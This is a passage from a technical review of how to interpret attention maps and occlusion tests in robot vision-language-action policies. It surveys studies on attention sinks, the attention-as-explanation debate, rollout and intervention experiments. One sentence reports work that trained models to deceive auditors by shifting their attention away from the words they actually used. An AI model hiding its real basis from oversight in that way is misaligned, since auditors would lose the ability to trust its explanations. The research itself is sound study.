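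On a real robot arm, average success over seven tasks rose from 50.3% to 67.4%. Success rose most for closing a drawer (60% to 96%) and building a line of dominoes (12% to 40%), but fell for stacking cubes by size (80% to 76%). On the four suites of the simulated LIBERO benchmark, no success rate changed by more than a percentage point.

Attention moved from flat background regions towards grippers and target objects, as one would expect if the registers were now summarizing the scene instead. Replacing the registers with random noise lowered success. Koo and colleagues conclude that they contain meaningful spatial information.

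The noise test shows that the policy uses the registers' contents, but it is weaker evidence that those contents describe the current scene. Setting π0.5's start token to zero also changed the action considerably, even though that token's contents were nearly the same in every scene, so noise could similarly disrupt a policy whose registers held only a constant. Replacing the registers with ones from another scene would be a better test. RetoVLA also fills its registers through a layer added for that purpose, so its results provide little evidence about whether SmolVLA was already storing anything in background patches.

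### Too many patches and an easier route

A policy can also put much of its attention on the background simply because there is so much of it, an effect called dilution. Suppose that an image has n_t task patches and n_b background patches, and that a task patch scores s higher than a background patch before softmax. The background then receives

background share = n_b / (n_b + n_t · eˢ)

With 46 task patches and 210 background patches, as in the earlier example, the background's share of attention is 82% when s is 0, 63% when s is 1 and 19% when s is 3. No background patch needs to be special, so the excess weight should be spread widely rather than concentrated in a few bright cells. Removing background patches should also lower the share. If half of the 256 patches were removed, all of them background, the share at s = 1 would fall from 63% to 40%.

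*FocusVLA* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) attributes scattered attention to the number of image tokens, noise from the background, and a shortcut that lets the policy bypass image details. The paper studies VLA-Adapter, a small VLA in which a separate network produces the actions. That network can draw on the image tokens and on "action queries", which are learned tokens that have already collected information inside the vision-language model. A single softmax divides attention among the image tokens, action queries and action tokens. Zhang and colleagues argue that the policy comes to rely on the action queries because they are easier to use, and never learns to find the right patches.

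To test this, they compared four designs on LIBERO-Long, the suite of long tasks, with each of three kinds of visual features. The basic design used all image tokens without restriction. The second merged every 2 by 2 block of patches into one, the third weakened the image signal with a single learned number called a gate, and the fourth, which they call cascaded attention, gave each source of information its own softmax. All three changes improved success, and cascaded attention improved it most.

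By the formula above, the gain from merging patches can't come from reducing the background's share of attention within the image. Merging divides the numbers of task and background patches by the same factor, so the share stays the same if the scores do. But merging also leaves fewer image tokens to compete with the action queries.

The gate in VLA-Adapter may explain the scattered maps. It multiplies the image scores before softmax, and training drove it close to zero. As the formula is written, this brings all the image scores close to zero. The image still receives attention, but every patch gets nearly the same weight, so the background's share of that attention roughly matches its share of the image's area. Rescaling the colours would then turn tiny differences between patches into bright spots.

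Further experiments covered all four LIBERO suites, with 500 trials on each.

| Attention | Image tokens kept | Gate | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single softmax | 512 | None | 93.6% |
| Cascaded | 512 | None | 97.0% |
| Cascaded | 384 | None | 97.8% |
| Cascaded | 256 | None | 98.0% |
| Cascaded | 128 | None | 96.3% |
| Cascaded | 256 | One number | 97.3% |
| Cascaded | 256 | Separate for each feature | 98.2% |

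Cascaded attention added 68 successes in 2,000 trials, too many to be explained by chance variation in the trials. Keeping only the 256 highest-scoring tokens added another 20. The best gate added 4 more, a difference that chance could easily explain. Success fell when only 128 tokens were kept, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this removed useful detail along with the background.

The results support the claim that the policy had been making poor use of the image, but the reason is less clear. Cascaded attention removes the competition with the action queries, but it also adds a network that combines the three results, which may account for part of the gain. The example maps became much more concentrated on objects and contact points, but the full method sets the weight of every discarded token to zero, so half the image is dark by construction.

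If a policy bypasses its image patches, changing them should have little effect on the action, whether they show the cup or the wall. π0.5 almost always failed when Shi and colleagues blocked the direct route from image to action, so it does not bypass its patches. The bypass found in VLA-Adapter therefore can't be assumed in other designs.

### A background that predicted the action

Imitation learning trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action from anything in the observation that helps. Suppose the demonstrator always reaches left in front of a blue wall and right in front of a white one. The wall's colour then predicts the direction perfectly, and it may be easier to learn than the position of a small cup. A policy that uses the colour will do well on the training data and fail when someone repaints the wall. This is a case of causal confusion, which means relying on a cue that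 accompanied the right action without causing it.

In this case, a worried viewer is roughly right about the bright patch, because the wall's appearance affects the action through the wall's value vector. None of the experiments on sinks and registers tested for such a shortcut. Gong and colleagues observed a drop in success with distractors in the background, which would be consistent with a shortcut, but their networks had no attention weights.

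Tests with a changed background give only partial evidence that a policy has learned a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues had a real robot grasp fruit against backgrounds of different colours and textures, and FocusVLA succeeded more often than the policies they compared it with. This is evidence of FocusVLA's robustness, but it doesn't show that the other policies had learned a shortcut, since an unfamiliar background can disturb a policy that never used the familiar one to choose its action.

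The direction of the error would be more informative. If the policy with the two walls has learned the shortcut, it should reach right when the cup is on the left in front of the white wall. A policy that only has trouble with unfamiliar images should not make this error, because both walls were in its training data. Another test is to retrain the policy with the wall colours assigned at random. Attention due to the shortcut should then fade, while attention due to SigLIP's position embeddings should remain.

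Using the background is also sometimes helpful. The edge of a table can help a policy estimate the camera's position, and this cue remains useful as long as the table and camera stay in place.

### The same heatmap from different causes

An attention map in which a patch of wall is brightest and the cup is dim can have several explanations. In a policy like the BEHAVIOR entry before its repair, the wall may only be where an oversized position embedding falls. In an encoder like DINOv2, the wall patch may hold a description of the whole scene, including the cup, so erasing the patch could do damage even though the wall itself is irrelevant. In a policy like VLA-Adapter, the bright patch may be a slight peak in nearly uniform attention and a sign that the policy makes poor use of the image. In a policy trained on the blue and white walls, the wall may be the reason the robot reaches in the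 wrong direction. The same uncertainty applies to a driving model that attends to the sky.

The length of the weighted value vectors helps rule out some explanations for attention on background patches. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) adds up these vectors for each type of input in two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and finds that instruction tokens contribute less to the action than images or the robot's state do. Doing the same for background patches would distinguish typical sinks, which contribute little, from patches that contribute a lot. It would not distinguish a useful summary of the scene from a harmful shortcut, since both can contribute a lot.

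## Does a high attention weight mean the region was used?

A token with a high attention weight is more likely than others to have affected the output, but experiments have repeatedly found high-weight tokens that had little effect on the output and low-weight tokens that did affect it. Researchers first debated this in 2019 about text classifiers, which were much simpler than robot policies, but the arguments also apply to attention maps of camera images.

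### The dispute over text classifiers

Most of the models in the dispute had a recurrent network that read the text in both directions and produced one vector per word, called a hidden state. A single attention layer then took a weighted average of the hidden states, and a classifier turned the average into a decision, such as "negative review". Many papers coloured each word by its weight and presented the brightest words as the reason for the decision.

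Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain a decision, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and very different weights should produce a different prediction.

They compared the attention ranking of the words with two other rankings. One used gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the input. The other, leave-one-out, used the change in output after deleting each word. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, attention's average correlation for film reviews was about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with leave-one-out. For newsgroup posts about baseball or hockey, the correlations were between 0.05 and 0.14. Gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either.

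To test whether different weights change the prediction, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the weights. They searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the predicted probabilities by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. The weights they found often differed from the originals by nearly the maximum possible amount. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", but the prediction stayed the same. An exception was a model for detecting diabetes from hospital discharge notes. When it predicted diabetes, changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words in the note are enough to indicate the disease.

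Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent network is responsible, because the hidden state for "was" can contain information about every other word in the review. When they used a simpler network that processed each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients rose from 0.37 to 0.65 for film reviews. So although the prediction hardly depended on the attention weights, the model may still have used the word "waste", because information about it could have reached the classifier through the hidden state for "was". An image encoder also mixes information between patches, so a robot policy's actions might hardly change under very different attention weights, even if they depend heavily on the cup.

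Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed items instead of rearranging the weights, by setting an item's weight to zero and rescaling the others to sum to 1. They then checked whether the decision changed. In their main model, the final attention layer weighted whole sentences, usually ten or fewer per document. Removing the sentence with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, but in 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision. Redundancy explains some of this, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences.

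Serrano and Smith then removed items in order of attention weight, highest first, until the decision changed. This usually took fewer removals than a random order, but ordering items by gradient often took fewer still. In every model that mixed information between items, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. Decisions changed after fewer removals in models that mixed only neighbouring words, and after even fewer in models without mixing, where attention did about as well as gradients or better. They conclude that attention is a noisy predictor of importance.

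Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without using the part of the model that normally computes them, so a trained model might never produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be one valid explanation among several.

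To find out whether a real model could have such different weights, they trained new models with the loss

loss = difference in predictions − λ · difference in attention weights

where both differences are relative to an ordinary model and λ sets how strongly training pushes the weights apart. On all four tasks they found models that were about as accurate as the originals, with an average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the weights of at least 0.4, out of a maximum of 0.69. So very different weights are possible in a trained model, but they are harder to reach than the search on single texts had suggested.

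Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether the models needed attention by training versions that gave every word the same weight. In another test, they trained a simple network that saw each word without its context, using fixed attention weights taken from other models. The scores below are F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms. A perfect score is 1.

| Task | Model with learned attention | Model with equal weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, original model's weights | Simple network, adversarial weights |
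|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Sentences from film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Full film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

On two news tasks outside the table, using equal weights lowered the score by less than 0.01, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped those tasks as poor tests of whether attention explains a model's predictions. On the remaining tasks, the original weights helped the simple network, and the adversarial weights did much worse on three of the four. This suggests that ordinary attention weights are higher on words that are informative for the task. The results are weaker evidence about which words the original model used, because that model could also get the content of those words through other hidden states.

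They conclude that the answer depends on the kind of explanation someone wants. A plausible explanation convinces a person, while a faithful one matches what actually determined the output. A heatmap that highlights a cup is plausible to anyone who knows the robot should pick it up. Only a faithful map would help predict what the robot will do if someone repaints the wall.

### Later work on both sides

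A later paper, *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019), trained models to move their attention away from a chosen set of words, so that the weights the models actually used could mislead an auditor. Similarly, a training term that rewards a robot policy for attending to objects can change the attention map without changing what the policy uses.

Other results were more favourable to attention. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) repeated Serrano and Smith's removal test on recurrent models trained to keep their hidden states different from one another. Their decisions changed after far fewer removals than those of ordinary models, which fits the idea that mixing is the main problem. In question answering, even an ordinary model changed its decision quickly, because removing the words of the answer removed the information it needed. *Revisiting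 Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) failed to train adversarial models with different attention weights for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Attention may be more informative when the answer lies in one place. Picking up a named cup resembles such a task, although none of these experiments involved images or actions.

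*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes that most models in the debate had only one attention mechanism, unlike transformers. It suggests that researchers who want to know which inputs mattered could instead use saliency methods, which score each input by its effect on the output.

In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argue that earlier formal arguments against attention as an explanation of transformer outputs were incorrect. They separate out the components of the attention matrix that affect the output, which they call efficient attention, and report that it provides minimal necessary and sufficient conditions for predicting the output on language tasks that require context. Even if they are right, this doesn't justify treating an ordinary heatmap as an explanation, because the heatmap shows all the weights. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*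 (2024) concludes that neither side of the debate has definitive theoretical support.

### Weights and contributions

The three-patch example showed how a short value vector can cancel a large weight. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* measured how often this happens in BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. A head multiplies each value vector by an output matrix before adding the result to the token, so the study measured the length of

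α · f(x), with f(x) = (xWⱽ + bⱽ)Wᴼ

where x is the vector of the attended token, α is its weight, Wⱽ and bⱽ produce the value vector, and Wᴼ is the output matrix.

The correction was modest for most tokens. The length of f(x) typically stayed within about 22% of the head's average, and for ordinary words it had almost no correlation with the weight (−0.06). For the separator token, which marks the end of a passage, the correlation was −0.69, so higher weights tended to come with shorter vectors, and the token contributed little despite its large weights. If image patches behave similarly, weights may indicate the contributions of ordinary patches fairly well, but not those of the few unusually bright patches in an attention map that people notice first.

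A token with a short value vector can still contribute a lot if its attention weight is high enough. For the layer of π0.5 in which the start token most outweighs the image, multiplying the weights and value lengths that Zheng and colleagues measured gives about 0.57 for the start token and at most about 0.15 for the whole image. This estimate is rough because it uses a median length for the image and leaves out the output matrix, but it suggests that the start token adds more than the image in that layer even after accounting for length. The start token adds nearly the same vector in every scene, so its large contribution doesn't show that anything in the current scene affected the action.

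### Mixing between layers

Attention rollout, the multiplication of attention matrices described earlier, comes from Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, who wanted to correct for the information that tokens pick up from one another in earlier layers. If A is a layer's matrix of attention weights, averaged over heads, the matrix that rollout uses for that layer is

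Â = 0.5A + 0.5I

where the identity matrix I again stands for what a token keeps of its own content. As *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains with a small example, multiplying these matrices amounts to multiplying the weights along every path from an input to the final token and adding up the paths.

Suppose the wall patch in the first layer gives 0.8 of its attention to the cup and 0.2 to itself, while the cup and the action token attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the action token gives 0.9 of its attention to the wall and 0.1 to the cup. A map of the second layer alone shows the wall nine times as bright as the cup. Rollout gives the cup 0.45 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.23 and the wall 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27, with the remaining 0.5 going to the action token itself. Rollout therefore attributes nearly half of what the action token took from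 the image to the cup.

The result depends on rollout's assumption that tokens keep half of their own content at each layer, a proportion it doesn't measure in the model. If they kept 90%, the cup would get 0.017 and the wall 0.083, so the wall would again be almost five times as bright.

Abnar and Zuidema tested the method on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb should be singular because its subject is "key". They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" marker, ranked the words by how much this changed the probability of the correct answer, and compared that ranking with three based on attention. One of these, attention flow, treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and computes how much could flow from each input to the final token.

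| Ranking | Correlation, layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Raw attention was informative in the first layer, before much mixing had occurred, and nearly useless in the middle layers. Rollout and flow did much better in the later layers. But the improvement almost vanished in DistilBERT, a larger pretrained model tested on judging sentiment, where the last-layer correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. A rollout map of a large pretrained policy therefore needs its own check against interventions.

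Abnar and Zuidema also warn that rollout favours early tokens in models, such as OpenVLA, where each token attends only to those before it. If OpenVLA's sequence lists the image patches row by row from the top, rollout would favour the upper part of the image, which often shows background.

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) criticizes rollout's evaluation for comparing it only with raw attention and not with other ways of assigning relevance. Its method combines attention with relevance scores and gradients for a particular output, and removes negative contributions. It can therefore produce different maps for different outputs of the same forward pass. Rollout can't, because it uses only the attention weights. In a robot policy, a similar method might give one map for moving the arm sideways and another for closing the gripper.

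### Heads and inputs missing from the map

Averaging attention over heads can hide a head that matters, as in the earlier case where one head attends to the cup and seven don't. Maps of single heads would reveal it, but measuring how much its output affects the action requires changing the head or switching it off. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes a shift in the field towards such interventions, and treats attention maps as a source of plausible hypotheses about a model, not as an account of its mechanism. Kang and colleagues found that moving attention away from sinks helped only in selected heads, which also suggests that heads have different functions.

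A heatmap over one camera image also leaves out every other input. In the two-armed setup with π0, a heatmap of the head camera's image covers only a third of the patch tokens. The policy could locate the cup through a wrist camera while the head camera's heatmap is brightest on the wall.

A heatmap over a camera image can't show attention on the robot's joint positions. If the demonstrations of a task all follow a similar path, the current joint positions predict much of the next movement, and a policy could learn to continue the path while making little use of the camera images. The heatmap would still show a bright patch because it is rescaled. Reporting the total attention on each camera and on the joint positions would make this easier to spot, although those totals are also attention weights and don't establish which inputs the policy used.

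### Keeping and discarding image tokens in CogACT

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Magnitude*, tested whether the image tokens that receive the most attention are the useful ones in a robot policy. They ran simulated tabletop tasks with CogACT, a VLA that combines a Llama 2 language model with a separate action generator. The policy normally receives 256 image tokens, but they kept either the 45 with the highest attention or the 45 ranked lowest within a larger group of highly ranked tokens. The second set therefore excluded the most attended tokens, but its tokens were not the least attended of the 256.

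The value of highly attended tokens depended on the task. In the drawer task, the success rate was 77.3% with the second set and 72.7% with all 256 tokens, and the 45 most attended tokens did considerably worse than the second set. When the robot had to move one object near another, the success rate was 80.0% with the most attended tokens, 73.8% with the second set, and 83.8% with all tokens.

The experiment measures whether tokens are useful, which is different from whether the policy uses them. A patch with high attention can influence the policy by misleading it, and removing that patch can raise success. The attention scores also sum the attention each image token receives from all tokens, so they differ from a map of attention from action tokens alone.

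Liu and colleagues suspect that in cases like the drawer task, attention stays fixed on harmful features such as background textures. They found that the ranking of the most attended tokens changed less from layer to layer when those tokens were harmful. This consistency separated the two kinds of case with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But they seem to have labelled the cases by task, so the measure may partly distinguish drawer scenes from other scenes. They also don't report how many of the harmful tokens were in the background.

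They used the consistency measure to decide how many highly attended tokens to keep and how many to choose by other means. Keeping 56 tokens, the better version raised CogACT's average success from 72.7% to 78.1% in scenes that resembled the real robot's surroundings. FastV, an existing method that keeps only highly attended tokens, reached 74.1%. In the same kind of scenes, both methods lowered OpenVLA's success from 34.3% to about 28%. Discarding most of the image can therefore help one policy and hurt another, and a gain is weak evidence that the discarded tokens were distracting background.

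### Editing action tokens in π0.5

Zheng and colleagues edited tokens inside the part of π0.5 that generates actions. The model plans 50 movements at a time, with one action token for each, and the robot carries out the first five before the model plans again. The first and last action tokens together received 5.4% of the attention among action tokens, compared with 4.0% if attention were uniform. On average, these two tokens each received roughly 1.4 times as much attention as the tokens between them.

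The team made three kinds of edit. Masking removes a token from the attention calculation and shares its weight among the remaining tokens. Zeroing keeps the weights but sets the token's value vector to zero. Replacement keeps the weights and the value vector's length, but takes the vector's direction from another scene. The team applied each edit in every layer and ran 250 simulated trials. The unedited policy succeeded in 45.2% of them.

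| Edit | Action tokens edited | Change in success, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | First and last | +3.2 |
| Zeroing | First and last | +2.8 |
| Replacement, from three different scenes | First and last | −3.6, −7.2, −3.2 |
| Replacement | Third and fourth | −28.4 |
| Replacement | Third and fifth | −25.2 |

Replacing the less attended tokens did far more damage. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the robot carries out the third, fourth and fifth movements but never reaches the last one. Editing interior tokens that the robot leaves unused would have separated the effect of position from the effect of execution, but Zheng and colleagues did not do this. Replacing the first and last tokens changed the average only slightly, but the changes on single tasks ranged from −18 to +14 points, so those tokens aren't irrelevant.

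The size of the change in the action was also a misleading guide to its effect on success. With two of the three replacement scenes, editing the first and last tokens changed the executed movements by 0.016 and 0.017 in the model's units, compared with 0.006 for editing interior tokens. Yet the interior edits caused many more failures, presumably because a small error at the wrong moment can ruin a grasp even when larger errors at other times are harmless.

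In the same study, Zheng and colleagues in effect repeated Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with equal weights. When they spread the attention among action tokens evenly, successes on three tasks fell from 58 to 6 out of 150. When they instead used a fixed pattern that came from other tasks and depended only on the distance between two action tokens, the policy succeeded 64 times. On those tasks the policy needed the general shape of its attention, but the shape didn't have to reflect the current scene. On two further tasks the fixed pattern lowered successes from 23 to 14 and from 34 to 21 out of 50.

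These numbers concern attention among action tokens, so they aren't direct evidence about walls or tables. An action token represents part of the planned movement, while a patch token carries information from the camera, so there is no reason to expect the same 25-point loss from editing a patch with a low attention weight. But the study does provide a counterexample to the assumption that a higher weight means a more important token, in a model whose image attention people also interpret.

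The three edits could also be applied to image patches, but their results can differ widely for the same token. For π0.5's start token, masking changed the predicted action by a median of 0.036, far less than zeroing the value vector and far more than replacing that vector with one from another scene. Anyone who tests a high-attention patch of wall this way has to decide whether they want to know if the policy needs something at that position or if it needs what the camera currently shows there.

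## How can covering or changing a region test its influence?

To find out whether a robot policy depends on a poster behind the table, a researcher can cover the poster in a camera image and see whether the planned movement changes. The test has five steps: choose a region, choose what to put in its place, run the policy on both images, measure the difference between the two actions, and compare it with the effect of similar edits elsewhere in the image. If I is the original image, I′ is the same image with region R replaced, and π(I) is the action the policy computes from I, the basic measurement is

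D(R) = ‖π(I′) − π(I)‖

The instruction, the joint positions and the images from the other cameras stay the same while the region is covered or changed. An action usually combines positions, angles and a gripper command, so it is better to measure the change in each separately. A single total would add millimetres to degrees and could hide a change in when the gripper closes.

### From grey squares to blurred game frames

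Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested an image classifier this way in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They slid a grey square across a photograph and mapped the probability of the correct class at each position. Covering a Pomeranian's face made the label "Pomeranian" much less likely, and if the dog's ball was still visible, the classifier predicted "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in the last convolutional layer responded to text on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. Researchers therefore knew, years before the dispute over attention, that a strong response inside a network does not reliably indicate influence on the output.

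A grey square also adds edges and a colour that were not in the image. A variant from 2014, described in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), filled the square with random pixels instead. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, chose blur for their tests on agents that play video games from the screen:

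I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

Here A is a blurred copy of the frame and M is a soft round mask centred on one pixel, so the frame is blurred near that pixel and unchanged elsewhere. The influence score is half the squared change in the agent's outputs, computed at every fifth pixel.

"Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents" also checked its blur test on agents for which the answer was known. Some agents, trained to copy an expert, saw "hint pixels" at the top of the screen that encoded the expert's most likely move. Control agents saw random values there. The two groups were indistinguishable in play, but the blur test clearly separated them. A similar check would work for a robot policy. Researchers could add a coloured marker to the training images that gives away the next movement, and see whether the occlusion test finds it.

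The blur test also gave some surprising results. In the racing game Enduro, a weak agent was sensitive to the distant mountains but not to the car it should have avoided. In Pong, an agent that won over 95% of the time was barely sensitive to the approaching ball. Greydanus and colleagues attribute this to the ball's fully predictable path. The agent also had a memory, and the test blurred only the current frame, so the memory may still have held the ball's position from earlier frames.

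### What to put in the region's place

A covered image is unlike the model's training images, so the cover itself can change the output. Jain, Salman and colleagues call this effect missingness bias in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022). When they blacked out small squares of photographs, a convolutional classifier's predictions shifted towards classes such as "crossword puzzle" and "maze". This happened whether they removed the most prominent squares first, the least prominent first, or squares at random. Filling the squares with an average or random colour gave similar results. Blurring reduced the bias but left information behind, since a person could still roughly recognize many fully blurred images.

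The bias can make an influence map almost meaningless. Jain and colleagues tested LIME, which removes many regions in random combinations and estimates a score for each region. When the fill colour changed, LIME's top regions for the convolutional network overlapped little more than randomly chosen regions would. Removing those top regions also changed the network's predictions no faster than removing random ones.

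In a vision transformer, a researcher can drop the patch tokens instead of painting over the pixels. Dropping tokens largely removed the bias, while black pixels in the same kind of model had an intermediate effect. In a robot policy, the researcher would have to drop the tokens before the vision encoder's first attention layer, because after that other tokens may already carry information about the missing region. Dropping a patch that serves as an attention sink isn't neutral either.

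Black patches can also distort a transformer's predictions. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a vision transformer that correctly detected a brain tumour in a scan but classified the scan as healthy after irrelevant parts were blacked out, with the tumour still visible. The paper's remedy leaves the model unchanged and learns a correction Wz + b for its output scores z, so that predictions on masked images match those on the originals. The correction takes little compute, but because it is trained to recover the original prediction even when the mask covers the evidence, it could also hide some real dependence on the masked region. Retraining on masked images is another remedy, though it produces a different model from the one under test.

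Inpainting, in which a generative model fills the gap with plausible content, makes the image look more natural. It can also introduce artefacts, for example by painting out a cup and leaving its shadow. Since no fill is neutral, it makes sense to compare several and apply each one to a control region of the same size. The control should also be about as far from the gripper as the region under test. Here is an invented example, with the average shift of the planned grasp in millimetres:

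| Fill | Over the poster | Over an equal area of blank wall |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 11 | 8 |
| Average colour | 7 | 3 |
| Blur | 1 | 0 |
| Inpainted blank wall | 5 | 1 |

The 11 mm shift from the black box is mostly due to the box itself. But three of the four fills shift the grasp 3 to 4 mm more when they cover the poster than when they cover blank wall, which suggests that the poster has some influence of its own. Blurring the poster shows little because its colours and position remain visible. Blurring the blank wall is also a weak control because it hardly changes the image. Placing the same cover at 50 background positions would show how unusual the poster's effect is.

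The fill matters in real policies too: in the background edits by Shi and colleagues, black did far more damage than a coarse mosaic.

Researchers also have to choose the region's shape. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) compares blurred circles with methods that use random masks or segments of similar pixels. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2026), in *Concept Regions Matter*, group patches with similar embeddings and mask each group as a whole. This can cover an entire object when a small square would leave enough of it visible to recognize.

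### When covering one region changes nothing

A policy may get the same information from several places. For example, its head and wrist cameras might both show the cup, with either view enough to plan the grasp.

| Cup in head camera | Cup in wrist camera | Shift of the planned grasp |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | Visible | 0 mm |
| Covered | Visible | 0 mm |
| Visible | Covered | 0 mm |
| Covered | Covered | 60 mm |

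Covering both views of the cup shows that the policy uses it, while covering only one view at a time would wrongly suggest that the policy ignores it. Ten regions have 1,024 possible combinations of covered and visible, so researchers have to choose which to test. Good candidates to cover together are two views of the same object, an object and its shadow, or the current frame and the frames before it.

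A researcher can also cover everything and then uncover one region. In the example, uncovering either view restores the original grasp, so each view is sufficient although neither is necessary. However, an almost fully covered image is very unfamiliar to the policy, which makes missingness bias worse.

Redundancy also occurs inside models. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam et al., 2025) found that language models contain several small sets of components, each sufficient for a task, and that an attention head's role depends on the other heads. If switching off one head changes nothing, that is therefore weak evidence that the head does nothing.

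### Random variation between runs

Policies such as π0 start from random noise, so they can plan different movements for the same image. Suppose the sideways position of the planned grasp has a standard deviation of 2.5 mm across random seeds. The difference between two runs on the same image then has a standard deviation of 2.5 × √2, or about 3.5 mm. If the grasp moves by 3 mm in a single comparison after the poster is covered, the shift could easily come from the random noise alone.

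One remedy is to start both runs from the same noise, so that any difference comes from the edit, and to repeat this with several noise samples. Another is to average many independent runs. With 50 runs per image, the standard error of the difference between the averages is 2.5 × √(2/50) = 0.5 mm, so a 3 mm shift would be clear. The average has to keep the direction of each shift, because averaging only the distances D(R) would not remove the noise. Distances are never negative and so can't cancel.

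Averages can also mislead when a policy has two good options. If it passes a bottle on the left in half of its runs and on the right in the other half, the average path goes through the bottle. A better measure is how often the policy passes on each side, with and without the edit.

### Recorded frames and moving robots

An open-loop test measures the change in action on recorded frames, but a robot's movements determine what it sees next. Suppose an edit pushes the gripper 1 mm to the left at every step, and the policy corrects a fraction k of the existing error each time. The error then develops as

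eₜ₊₁ = (1 − k)eₜ + 1 mm

If the policy corrects nothing, the gripper is 100 mm off after 100 steps. If it corrects a fifth of the error at each step, the error levels off at 5 mm, which may be harmless. The recorded frames would show the same 1 mm change in both cases.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found such a mismatch in Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. Their influence maps often gave the displayed score as high a value as the player's own figure. The researchers then froze the displayed score during play, counted it down, reset it or made it random. The agent earned less, typically because it died early, but the influence of the score region over time stayed much the same. Across the edits, changes in influence and changes in reward had a correlation of only 0.04 to 0.27.

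Closed-loop tests measure whether the robot still completes the task, which is usually what matters. They need many trials, though, because each trial gives only a success or a failure. A robot can also succeed even though its movements changed, so an unchanged success rate doesn't prove that the region had no influence. With a wrist camera, the cover also has to follow the region as the arm moves.

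### Changing objects instead of pixels

Covering part of a game screen with a grey square produces an image that the game could never display, whereas moving an object in the game's internal state produces a valid frame. Atrey and colleagues edited the internal state to test a popular claim about Breakout, a game in which the player breaks bricks with a ball. Influence maps highlighted gaps in the wall of bricks, and people inferred that agents aim for these "tunnels". When the researchers moved the bricks sideways, the high influence did not reliably follow the tunnel. The influence became weaker after a shift to the left and stronger after a shift to the right, so it depended on where the tunnel was on the screen.

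They also surveyed 46 claims about game-playing agents that rested on influence or attention maps. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

In robotics, a researcher can edit the simulator's scene or physically rearrange the table. Different edits test for different things:

| Edit | What a changed action shows | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the cup | The policy depends on the cup or on something that disappeared with it | Which property of the cup matters |
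| Swap it for another object | The difference between the objects matters | Whether shape, size or texture caused the change |
| Recolour it | Colour matters | Whether the policy uses colour to find the cup, or the new colour is simply unfamiliar |
| Move it | The cup's position, or something that moved with it, matters | Which features the policy uses to locate it |

Moving an object is especially informative because the size and direction of the expected change are known in advance. If the cup moves 50 mm to the left, the planned grasp should do the same. The ratio of the grasp's shift to the cup's shift is then 1, while a policy that ignored the cup's position would have a ratio of 0. The same test works for the background. If only the poster moves and the grasp moves with it, the policy is using the poster to locate something. An unfamiliar scene could also disturb the grasp, but it would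 be unlikely to make the grasp follow the poster over several positions.

Object edits can change more than the researcher intends. Moving the cup may uncover a red mat, or put the cup where the arm can hardly reach it. Atrey and colleagues call interventions with such side effects "fat-hand". If the cup is removed, an instruction to pick it up has no correct response, so the action may change a great deal without the researcher being able to judge whether it changed in the right way.

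### Changing values inside the policy

Researchers can also leave the image alone and block attention from the action tokens to chosen patches. As *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) describes for models that answer questions about images, this means adding −∞ to the relevant scores before softmax. The blocked weights become 0 and the others grow so that they again sum to 1:

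new weight = old weight / (1 − total blocked weight)

In the earlier example with weights of 0.2 for the cup, 0.2 for the table and 0.6 for the wall, blocking attention to the wall raises the other two weights to 0.5 each. If the action changes, the cause may be the missing wall or the extra weight on the cup and table. Zeroing the wall's value vector instead would avoid this ambiguity because it leaves the weights unchanged, but the wall could still affect the action indirectly through other tokens.

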